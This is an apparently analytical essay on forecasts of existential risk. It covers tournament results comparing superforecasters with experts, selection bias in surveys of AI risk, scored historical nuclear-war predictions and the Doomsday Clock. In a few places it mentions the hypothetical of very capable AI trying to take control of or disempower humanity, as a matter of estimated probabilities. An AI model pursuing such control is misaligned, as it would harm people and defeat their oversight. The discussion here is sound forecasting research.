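Some of the two groups' agreement about powerful AI may be only in the wording. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at almost all mental work by 2100, but only a 2% chance that economic growth would exceed 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group put the chance of such growth at 43%. Some sceptics argued that a long tail of tasks would still need people, and that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe damage. They may have been picturing a much less capable system than the concerned group was when answering the same question.

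This disagreement reflects a difference in what each side counts as evidence. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, and wanted to see AI do something dangerous before they were persuaded. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and thought humanity's prospects would be poor once AI was much more capable than people. The sceptics' approach has worked well for forecasters on ordinary questions, but it would recognise a danger too late if the first clear demonstration of that danger was the catastrophe itself. The concerned group's approach avoids this delay but has no safeguard against plausible arguments that are wrong.

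Many of the sceptics didn't think of themselves as complacent. One described a 1% risk as high, and another thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The finding that the two groups were equally accurate by mid-2025 is based on 38 of 172 questions, a total that presumably counts each date separately. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

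Both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened. The first three rows are standard tests for language models.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
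| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes aren't independent, because they all resulted from the same general improvement in language models. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. If they amount to one surprise, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1. Either way, the experts understood the pace of AI better, though they too thought the Olympiad result unlikely.

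The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in these examples, as they had in the AI examples, where faster change made them more accurate. The two groups' equal overall accuracy therefore depends a good deal on which questions the organisers included.

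Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile. Yet individual participants did no better than two simple rules, which were to predict no change or to predict that the current trend would continue. Such rules suit questions about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and many of the questions were of these kinds. The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

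Accuracy on these questions did not show whose long-range estimates to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The forecasters most and least worried about AI had also given quite similar answers to 45 of the shorter-range questions, so scoring those answers could do little to show which group was right.

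### What faster AI progress means for the extinction estimates

Forecasters made their final updates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Olympiad result came ten years before the superforecasters' median date of 2035 and five years before the experts' median of 2030. In the 2023 group, the concerned members gave a 10% chance, and the sceptics 20%, that AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030, which AI systems have already done.

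The superforecasters underestimated the technology behind most of the risk, but their own conditional forecasts suggest only a limited correction to their extinction estimate, to about 1% if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The figure should probably be higher if it arrives much sooner, because there would be more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. But they gave only 3% even for a period extending at least 130 years after its arrival. The experts' estimates also rise if it arrives by 2070, so a faster timeline would raise both groups' estimates without helping to determine which is right.

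The remaining disagreement is about whether very capable AI would try to take control, whether people would stop it and whether it could kill everyone. A mathematics test can't resolve any of those questions. The 2023 participants also didn't treat mathematical ability as a warning sign. If AI solved new problems, the sceptics' median would be 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the concerned group's would be 20%, slightly lower than if AI didn't solve them.

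Superforecasters could reply that they were wrong about the speed of the technology but right about how well the world copes with new dangers. The 2025 results don't test the second claim. But their mistake does weaken one of their main arguments, that the world changes slowly, because the field that matters most here changed much faster than they expected.

More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but it would again be evidence about the speed of progress. The risk questions for that year will be much less informative unless a catastrophe happens. Superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and AI experts 0.35%, so the absence of one would favour the superforecasters by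 only 1.003 to 1.

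## Who produces the estimates

Short-range accuracy hasn't shown whether experts or superforecasters give better estimates for 2100, so it matters how each group came to be asked. Hardly anyone ends up in a study of human extinction by chance. People choose to work on the subject, an organiser finds them, and they agree to answer and don't give up halfway. Their opinions can affect each of these steps. (This has nothing to do with the anthropic shadow, which concerns what survivors of past disasters can observe.)

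### From choosing the subject to giving a number

Someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a billion has little reason to spend a career on it. In the 2022 tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year on work related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. According to comments that quote the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its announcement page, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that gives existential risk a high priority.

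Recruitment probably strengthened this tendency. Ezra Karger, who led the tournament, says in the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris that his team wrote to university labs, companies and think tanks, and asked professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Analysts chose 80 experts based on their publications and work history: 32 in AI, 15 in existential risk generally, 12 each in biology and nuclear weapons, and nine in climate. Karger calls this a "convenience sample" and says the experts may have been younger than people would expect.

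*Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, offered participants $2,000 to $10,000 for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. It included endorsements from William MacAskill and from Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. Both are much better known on that forum than in fields such as climate science.

Three superforecasters who declined to take part told Karger that they thought the experts were wrong about these risks and that they wouldn't enjoy forecasting them. If others stayed away for the same reason, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general. The experts who took part may have been less worried than experts in general, because the most worried may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks.

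Of those who started, 72 of the 89 superforecasters finished, but only 39 of the 80 experts did. One participant who left early was sceptical about existential risk in general. They lost interest when nobody on their team discussed anything, and they were tired of rewording the same doubt for dozens of questions.

A commenter on the announcement suggests that personality also affects the estimates. A busy specialist who agrees to spend months debating extinction risk with strangers is probably unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and might more readily accept arguments that the risk is high. Superforecasters already forecast as a hobby, so taking part was less unusual for them. The organisers could test this by giving participants a personality questionnaire.

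Finally, many sceptics won't give a number. Yann LeCun refuses to, and Gary Marcus, another AI researcher, says only that extinction is "pretty unlikely". The philosopher David Thorstad is an exception. As a reviewer of Carlsmith's report, he put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. If five people say 20% and five others would say roughly zero but decline to answer, a compilation will show an average of 20% when the average opinion is about 10%.

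### How missing answers move a median

Suppose a researcher writes to 1,000 specialists, and the more worried they are, the more likely they are to reply.

| Opinion | Invited | Response rate | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| 1% | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| 5% | 200 | 25% | 50 |
| 20% | 200 | 40% | 80 |

The median opinion among all 1,000 is 1%, but the median of the 200 answers is 5%, even though everyone answered honestly. If the researcher knew each group's response rate, they could correct this by counting each answer from the first group ten times, each from the second group 6.7 times, and so on. But nobody knows how response rates vary with opinion, because nobody knows what the people who didn't reply think.

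When few people drop out of a survey, we can calculate the most their absence could have changed the result. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Even if the missing 5% were exactly the least worried people, the true median estimate would be at about the 47th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%.

The same calculation for the tournament gives much wider limits. If all 17 superforecasters who left had given lower estimates than everyone who stayed, the true median would be the 28th lowest of the 72 finishers' estimates, at about the 39th percentile. More experts left (41) than stayed (39), so their true median could be lower or higher than every finisher's estimate.

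The published medians seem to include most of the people who dropped out, since the data contain AI forecasts from 88 of the 89 superforecasters and 29 of the 32 AI experts. Dropout is a bigger problem for the finding that few people changed their minds, because more discussion might have persuaded those who left, though Karger suspects it wouldn't have.

There is no such limit on the effect of people who never start the survey. About 85% of the 20,000 researchers AI Impacts contacted didn't take part, and their answers could have moved the median anywhere. There is only indirect evidence that their absence didn't shift it far. The invitation was vague, the median was 5% among respondents who had thought little about the subject, and there are few AI safety researchers. Those researchers were probably keener to respond, and a few wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited, but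 only 10.3% of respondents reported a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

### Medians from different groups

The highest medians come from groups whose members were most likely to be worried before they were surveyed. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on existential security. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. The table compares these results with figures from earlier sections.

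| Group | Year | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience at the Harvard event, afterwards | 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, if development continues unimpeded | 70% |
| People working on long-term AI risk | 2021 | Future drastically less valuable because AI doesn't do what people intended, no end date | 30% |
| Attendees at the safety summit | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
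| Authors at AI conferences | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

The summit's 25% covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, but people often quote it as a probability of extinction, which makes it look eight times as high as the tournament experts' 3%. The summit's question also didn't specify a cause, so the experts' 6% for extinction from all causes is a better comparison. One attendee put extinction itself below 10% and thought disempowerment was a significant additional risk.

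The difference could even disappear. A commenter on the survey quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing literal extinction. If attendees agreed with him and their whole 25% came from takeovers, their estimate for extinction would be about 6%, the same as that of the tournament's experts. There is no evidence that the typical attendee agrees, and Greenblatt was allowing 300 years for the extinction to happen. The summit also took place more than three years after the tournament, and AI advanced a lot in between.

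The conference authors are a better comparison, because their question also included disempowerment and covered about the same period. The summit's median is five times theirs. Other causes and two more years of progress may explain part of that difference, but selection probably explains a good deal of it.

### Influences on people already in the field

People who have joined a field read the same things and listen to each other. A critic of the summit survey complained that the organisers invited people partly because they agreed with certain ideas, gave them memos by prominent members of the same group, and presented the poll as the view of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that the selection was reasonable for an event about existential risk, and that many attendees probably answered before reading the memos. The complaint is mainly about the survey's questions on priorities.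 The memos argued for more work on people using AI to seize power, an argument that wouldn't necessarily change anyone's estimate of total risk.

When members of a group defer to one another, one person's opinion can become the consensus. For example, one member of a group of ten might have studied a danger and estimate its probability at 20%, while the others would each say 1%. If those nine move halfway towards the specialist, the median rises from 1% to 10.5%, although still only one person has done any research. One biology expert in the 2022 tournament admitted to going along with everyone else on the AI questions. People may also try to please whoever is asking. Comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results* raise this possibility for the 2021 survey, because respondents knew that its author was very worried about AI and worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),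 which warns that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity.

Much of this work depends on a few funders. Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith when he wrote his report, arranged its reviews, and paid for the 2023 study of disagreement about AI. A funder can affect the results without asking for a particular answer. If it mostly hires people who are already worried, they will write most of the estimates. But Open Philanthropy's money has also supported sceptics, including half the participants in the 2023 study and Thorstad, one of Carlsmith's reviewers. AI Impacts says that it has little reason to please funders because it has found funding easy to get, and that much of the money raised for its survey goes to the respondents.

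Companies and campaigners have interests too. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) contrasts MIRI's warnings with the views of the investor Marc Andreessen, who considers technology the only lasting source of economic growth, and the research institute DAIR, which treats technology as political and dependent on its setting. Andreessen makes money from technology companies, while MIRI relies on donors who share its fears. An AI company's interest is harder to work out. Talk of extinction could attract regulation, but it also makes the company's product sound powerful, and strict rules might hurt smaller competitors more. Readers who know that a company has an interest therefore can't always tell whether to adjust its estimate up or down.

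The estimators are also concentrated in a few places. Most respondents to the 2021 survey who gave an affiliation worked for organisations in Oxford or the San Francisco Bay Area. A different group would probably worry about different risks. In 2025 the World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,300 experts from business, government and universities for its report on global risks. They ranked extreme weather as the worst danger of the next ten years, and the report didn't mention human extinction. The 2022 tournament had no question on the probability of a climate catastrophe. Climate experts had advised leaving it out because they thought the damage would come too slowly to kill a tenth of humanity within five years.

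Surveying researchers from a wider range of countries might not lower the estimates. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average, but their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was higher. Women were 66% as likely to respond and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

### Two criticisms and the replies

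Some of the sharpest criticism of the field has come from inside it. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp, writing from existential risk research centres at Oxford and Cambridge, argued that the field's methods were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. The 2024 version says that the field is dominated by a "techno-utopian approach", which defines existential risk by the loss of enormous future value and relies on ethical assumptions that most people don't share. Cremer and Kemp consider this undemocratic for a field that often speaks for humanity as a whole, and say it suits elites who are themselves adding to the danger.

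Their criticism is strongest against definitions of existential catastrophe. Whether a stagnant but contented world would count as one is a question of values, and a small group of philosophers has no special right to answer it for everyone. The criticism is weaker against estimates of how likely a pandemic is to kill everybody, because an unrepresentative group could still get that right.

In the essay series *Exaggerating the Risks*, Thorstad argues that well-known estimates of the risks from climate change, AI and biological attack are far higher than the evidence supports. If he is right, selection would help explain why so few people in the field objected.

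A common reply is that people may be worried because of what they have learned. Those who study asbestos are more afraid of it than most people, and they are right to be. A single survey of specialists can't show whether the worry or the study came first. The 2023 sceptics hardly changed their estimates after dozens of hours of work on AI risk, so study doesn't always cause alarm, but the organisers had chosen them because they were still sceptical after the 2022 tournament. A better test would be to pay randomly chosen people to study the subject for several months and compare their estimates before and after.

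Superforecasters also have blind spots. The Forecasting Research Institute found that they underestimated AI progress even more than the experts did, and some of them may have been misclassified. One participant said they were not a superforecaster but believed the organisers had counted them as one, and recalled a teammate who thought humanity couldn't go extinct unless God decided to end the world. A commenter on the tournament's announcement notes that several of the best performers in a 2023 forecasting contest, including Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but admits that the sample is tiny and that many of these forecasters belong to the same community.

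Although the biases run in both directions, Karger warns against taking a midpoint between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates, because both groups could be too high or both too low. He suggests trying each group's figure in turn. If a decision is the same with 0.38% as with 3%, it doesn't matter which group is right.

### What organisers have tried

The most useful change is to start from a defined list of people. AI Impacts does this with lists of conference and journal authors, so readers at least know which population the respondents came from. Karger would like to do something similar by sampling from about 2,000 experts chosen by a fixed rule. He also now prefers short surveys to four-month tournaments because fewer people drop out.

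Reporting results by subgroup lets readers check for some kinds of bias. The tournament's report separates specialists in each hazard from other experts, and AI Impacts compares respondents by gender, region and how much they have thought about the subject. In the 2023 study, the organisers chose to include equal numbers of sceptics and worried participants, so a median for the whole group would have been meaningless.

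Paying respondents helps attract people who don't care about the subject. A commenter on the tournament suggests recruiting academics who work on unrelated topics and whose time is as valuable as the experts'. AI Impacts already pays respondents $50 and proposes offering some of them much more. If people who respond only when offered the larger payment give lower estimates than the rest, the median from the ordinary survey is probably too high.

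## Past forecasts of nuclear war and other catastrophes, scored

Many people have forecast a nuclear war by a date that has now passed. A forecast can be scored only if it includes a defined event, a deadline and a probability, and most warnings of nuclear war lack at least one of these.

In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told an audience of American scientists that if the arms race continued and more countries joined it, some nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years. No nuclear bombs went off in that period except in tests.

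*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes a more careful attempt, an early Delphi exercise at the RAND Corporation. The panel on war gave a median of 10% for another major war within ten years and 25% within 25 years, although the report also gives the second figure as 20%. The panel seems to have meant a third world war, so Vietnam doesn't count. It expected such a war to start by escalation from a political crisis or a smaller war, and put only 7% on a surprise attack in calm times.

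Opinion was gloomier in the 1970s. Burns (1974), in *Professors Predict Strong Likelihood Of a Nuclear War*, quotes members of a Harvard–MIT seminar who thought nuclear war likely within 25 years unless the superpowers gave up the arms race and backed non-proliferation. Time reported much the same view from five experts at a Harvard Magazine symposium. These forecasts were hardly independent, since at least two people, Thomas Schelling and George Rathjens, belonged to both groups. They also can't be scored, because "likely" doesn't specify a probability. The physicist Richard Garwin, another member of the symposium, later put the chance of a small nuclear exchange by 2000 at 100% and of a large one at 50%, according to a colleague whom Orville quotes in *Prevention When There is No Cure*.

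Polls of the public are harder to score because they usually report how many people think a war is likely, rather than the probability each person assigns to it. Powell finds that Americans' expectations of nuclear war peaked in 1982. Moore's *Nuclear Tests By India And Pakistan Have Little Effect On Public Opinion* reports that in 1998 most Americans thought other countries would probably use nuclear weapons within ten years, which did not happen. In a recent YouGov poll, 46% of respondents thought the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years.

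The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected numerical probabilities from forecasters in 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, report that 11 experts on nuclear proliferation gave an average probability of 11% that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within 25 years. The other 23 forecasters gave an average of 18%.

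### The Lugar survey

Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 security experts in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar 2005) gives the exact questions, which makes it one of the easiest surveys of its kind to check. The table uses the survey's median answers, and the last column is the Brier score (lower is better).

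| Forecaster | Event and deadline | Probability | Happened? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, 1960 | Nuclear bombs go off by 1970 if the arms race continues | 100% | No | 1.00 |
| RAND panel, 1964 | Major war by 1974 | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| RAND panel, 1964 | Major war by 1989 | 25% | No | 0.06 |
| Garwin, about 1981 | Small nuclear exchange by 2000 | 100% | No | 1.00 |
| Garwin, about 1981 | Large nuclear exchange by 2000 | 50% | No | 0.25 |
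| Proliferation experts, 1997 | Nuclear weapon used in combat by 2022 | 11% | No | 0.01 |
| Other forecasters, 1997 | Nuclear weapon used in combat by 2022 | 18% | No | 0.03 |
| Lugar's experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack anywhere by 2010 | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Lugar's experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack anywhere by 2015 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Lugar's experts, 2005 | Biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths by 2015 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
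| Lugar's experts, 2005 | Dirty bomb affecting a major part of a city by 2015 | 40% | No | 0.16 |
| Lugar's experts, 2005 | Chemical terrorist attack with numerous deaths by 2015 | 15% | Disputed | 0.02 or 0.72 |

The chemical question shows how much can depend on wording. Insurgents in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2007, but the explosions probably killed more people than the gas did. The Syrian government killed hundreds of people with sarin in 2013, but the question was about terrorists.

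When an event doesn't happen, the Brier score is the square of the probability assigned to it. Ranking these forecasters by score is therefore the same as ranking them by optimism. Anyone who had said 0% every time would have beaten them all, so a low score here is weak evidence of skill.

Pessimistic forecasters are also easy to judge too harshly. Even if Lugar's four ten-year medians were all correct and the attacks were independent, there was a 33% chance of a decade without any of them. Yet in December 2009 a writer at Arms Control Wonk (2009) remarked that 2010 would have to be gruesome for Lugar's five-year estimates to be valid.

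The experts did much worse on a question with a numerical answer. Their median forecast was that six more countries would acquire nuclear weapons within 20 years, and 60 of the 63 who answered said at least two would. Only North Korea has carried out a first nuclear test since then.

### Famine, disease and the space shuttle

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He gave no probability but wrote as if this were certain, so a score close to 1 seems fair. Famines in that decade killed a few million people.

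Forecasts of pandemics did better, partly because pandemics are common. In 2008 the scientist Vaclav Smil put the chance of another influenza pandemic within 50 years at virtually 100%, and one began the next year. That pandemic was fairly mild, and Smil had declined to say how severe the next one would be. Martin Rees predicted in the early 2000s that bioterrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event by the end of 2020. Covid caused far more, but whether Rees was right depends on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, which is still disputed.

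Superforecasters underestimated the spread of Covid. On 20 February 2020 they gave only a 3% chance of more than 200,000 confirmed cases a month later. The count did exceed 200,000, so their forecast had a Brier score of 0.94.

The American public was too hopeful in 1945. Time reported a poll taken near the end of the Second World War in which 36% of Americans expected their country to be in another war within 25 years, while 20% thought there would never be another. American troops were fighting in Korea in 1950.

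The best-measured underestimate comes from engineering. Before the shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while some engineers said 1 in 100. Two shuttles were lost in 135 missions. The chance of at least two losses was about 39% at the engineers' rate and about one in a million at the managers' rate, so the record is very strong evidence against the managers' estimate. This test was possible only because the shuttle flew many times and people remained to record the losses.

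### What 81 years without nuclear war show

The same kind of comparison works for nuclear war, but much less decisively.

| Annual risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

Near-certainty fails badly. If Snow had meant a 99% chance in each decade, the annual risk would have been about 37%, and nobody could expect to get through 81 years of that. Moderate estimates are another matter. The quiet years are 4.7 times as likely at 0.1% a year as at 2%. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally plausible should now give the higher one a 17% chance, which is lower than before but far from negligible. Between 0.1% and 0.01%, the record favours the lower figure by only 1.08 to 1. (Laplace's rule gives 1.2% a year from the same 81 years, but it gets there by adding a prior.)

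The evidence would favour an annual rate of 0.1% over 2% by 20 to 1 only after about 156 years without a nuclear war, counting from 1945 to 2101. A single war would shift the odds by the same factor in the other direction, because a war in any given year is 20 times as likely at the higher rate. If one broke out next year, the evidence since 1945 would go from favouring the lower rate by almost five to one to favouring the higher rate by about four to one.

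All this assumes a constant risk. If the risk was 20% in 1962 and close to zero in most other years, we can infer little about the next crisis from having survived the Cold War. Tetlock and colleagues similarly note that their own study covers only one course of history, so the true annual risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 could have been 5% or a billion times smaller. At 5%, the chance of 25 years without nuclear war was 28%, so avoiding one wouldn't have taken extraordinary luck.

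### Warnings that change what happens

Defenders of a failed forecast often say that the warning helped prevent the event. Gordon and Helmer worried about such self-defeating prophecies in 1964. Their panel proposed 42 ways to make war less likely, including more secure command of nuclear forces and a superpower agreement to stop other countries from acquiring the weapons. If governments vigorously pursued the measures each expert favoured, the panel's median probability of a major war was 75% lower for the next ten years and 70% lower for the next 25. Governments later adopted some of these ideas, so the absence of war doesn't show that the original estimates of 10% and 25% were too high.

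The defence works best when the forecaster stated the condition in advance, as Snow and the 1974 seminar members did. Snow's condition partly failed, because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop most nuclear tests. But the superpowers kept testing underground and their arsenals kept growing into the 1980s, so much of the arms race he had warned about happened without the explosions he had forecast. Ehrlich can't use the defence, because he wrote that the deaths would come in spite of any emergency programme. Better crops and food aid therefore count against his forecast.

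Some warnings clearly prevented harm. In the 1970s, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and scientists later measured the gases' decline. The benefit of warnings about the millennium bug is less clear. Companies and governments spent heavily on fixing computers before 2000, but countries that did much less also had few serious failures, so some of the spending probably prevented nothing. Comparing those who acted on a warning with those who didn't is a better test of whether it prevented harm than relying on the forecaster's own account.

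Forecasters can avoid most of the confusion by giving conditional probabilities. If a disaster has a 20% chance when governments ignore a warning and a 10% chance when they act, and there is a 60% chance that they act, the forecast should be 14%. The 20% is still worth publishing as the risk if governments do nothing, but it isn't the overall forecast.

### The forecasts people remember

Snow's and Ehrlich's forecasts are famous because they were so confident and so wrong, while few people quote the RAND panel's 10%. Remembering mainly the confident failures can mislead people about forecasters as a group. In Lugar's survey, the median answer to the ten-year nuclear question was 20%, but four of the 79 experts who answered it gave a probability of 100%. Someone who heard only from those four would conclude that the whole field had failed.

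Selection also makes some forecasters look more accurate than they are, because after a disaster people look for someone who predicted it and forget how many other disasters that person predicted. For human extinction, the only forecasting errors anyone can record are false alarms, because no one would survive to record an extinction that forecasters had missed.

*Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on Tetlock and colleagues' study, praises it for scoring a whole set of forecasts rather than cherry-picking good or bad ones. There are very few studies like it.

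### Systematic tests over 25 years

Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 on subjects that change slowly. Forecasters in both years predicted which countries would test a nuclear weapon and declare that they had it. The 1997 forecasts also covered which countries' borders would change through war, negotiation or secession. Forecasters gave probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years, spending about a minute on each country.

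The table compares their average Brier scores with those of two simple rules. The first always predicts no change. The second assigns every country a probability equal to the share of countries that actually changed, which no forecaster could have known in advance.

| Subject and horizon | No change | Actual base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
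| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Experts predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than non-experts did. In 25-year forecasts, experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to test and declare a weapon (India, Pakistan and North Korea) and 9% to the rest, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. When experts gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts, so they weren't simply exaggerating the risk in their own field. Expertise made no difference to forecasts of border changes, which both groups gave too little probability.

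The sample was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and many of the questions were easy. For example, it was clear even to most non-specialists that Pakistan was more likely than Sweden to become a nuclear power. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by Tetlock's team, compares specialists' forecasts for randomly chosen pairs of countries, one that acquired nuclear weapons and one that didn't. It puts the chance that a specialist had given the first country a higher probability at 97%, even over 25 years, and suggests that easy questions and unusually good forecasters both contributed to this result.

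The forecasts of nuclear war from the same study deserve more caution. Experts scored better than non-experts, but only because they gave lower probabilities and there was no war. If a war had broken out before 2007, experts would have scored worse than non-experts (0.85 compared with 0.73). Forecasters who thought deterrence was fragile gave much higher probabilities than those who thought it robust, so one lucky or unlucky event would have decided which theory looked right.

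### Why there is so little evidence

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to learn from older forecasts covering ten years or more but mostly couldn't. He looked for existing studies, then paid for a new one, and ran into the same problems each time. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, their wording was often too vague to check, and the necessary data sometimes didn't exist by the deadline. Several of his examples match predictions in Gordon and Helmer's report, such as "reliable weather forecasts", with no standard for "reliable".

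Precise forecasts weren't necessarily informative either. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, which was within about 4% of the truth. But we can't tell whether this took any skill without knowing what a simple extrapolation would have given. Muehlhauser also found that organisers and funders had apparently never checked the results of the best-known long-range studies, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard. He thought Tetlock's work came closest to avoiding these problems, though its 25-year results weren't yet available.

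Those results apply only partly to existential risk. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects in which between 5% and 25% of cases would change over 25 years. Their forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of the answers were zero. Such a study can't show whether anybody can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, a distinction that most disputes about extinction require.

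A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, engineers and years of work, and specialists can watch for all of these. Border changes depend more on political decisions and accidents. Forecasts of whether a laboratory could build a dangerous pathogen probably resemble forecasts of nuclear weapons programs, and forecasts of how governments would respond to its release resemble forecasts of border changes. An estimate of the probability of extinction needs both, so technical expertise may improve only part of it. Experts had no overall advantage on the 2022 tournament's shorter-range questions.

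The 1997 group's next forecasts of nuclear war cover the period up to 2047. Experts gave a 29% chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat by then, and non-experts gave 30%, so the outcome will be little help in deciding which of the two to trust.

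## The Doomsday Clock and other indicators without probabilities

The Doomsday Clock is the best-known warning about nuclear war. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by scientists from the American atomic bomb project, has published it since 1947. The clock shows a time shortly before midnight, which stands for global catastrophe. It is now set at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. The people who choose the setting attach no probability to it, so nobody can score it as a forecast.

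### Who sets the Clock

Kennette Benedict, who ran the Bulletin from 2005 to 2015, tells the clock's history in *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015, republished by Transcend Media Service). The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the clock for the cover of the June 1947 issue, and chose seven minutes to midnight because "it looked good to my eye". The editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, then decided when to move the hand, based on conversations with scientists and officials in many countries. A board took over after he died in 1973. According to the Bulletin's page *Science and Security Board*, a 2008 vote gave the board its present form and name.

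Board members look at figures such as the number of nuclear weapons, the carbon dioxide in the air and the rate of sea level rise. They also consider things that are harder to measure, such as whether governments keep the agreements they sign. They don't use a formula to combine all this, and Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, told The Walrus in *The Doomsday Clock* that the time doesn't come from feeding data into computers. In an interview with CNN (2018), she said the board decides whether humanity is safer or at greater risk compared with a year earlier, and compared with the whole period since the 1940s.

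The hand has moved 27 times, 19 of them towards midnight. It was farthest from midnight in 1991, at 17 minutes, after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their strategic arsenals and took many weapons off alert. All eight moves since 2010 have been towards midnight.

The clock last moved in January 2026, from 89 seconds to midnight to 85. In *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board mainly blames national leaders for becoming more aggressive and abandoning cooperation. It cites three conflicts involving nuclear powers in 2025 (in Ukraine, between India and Pakistan, and over Iran's nuclear programme) and the coming expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. It also cites record carbon dioxide levels, the possibility of mirror life, AI that could help design pathogens, the military use of AI, and the spread of autocracy.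 The next announcement is expected in January 2027 (Talker News, *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?*, 2026).

### What 85 seconds could mean

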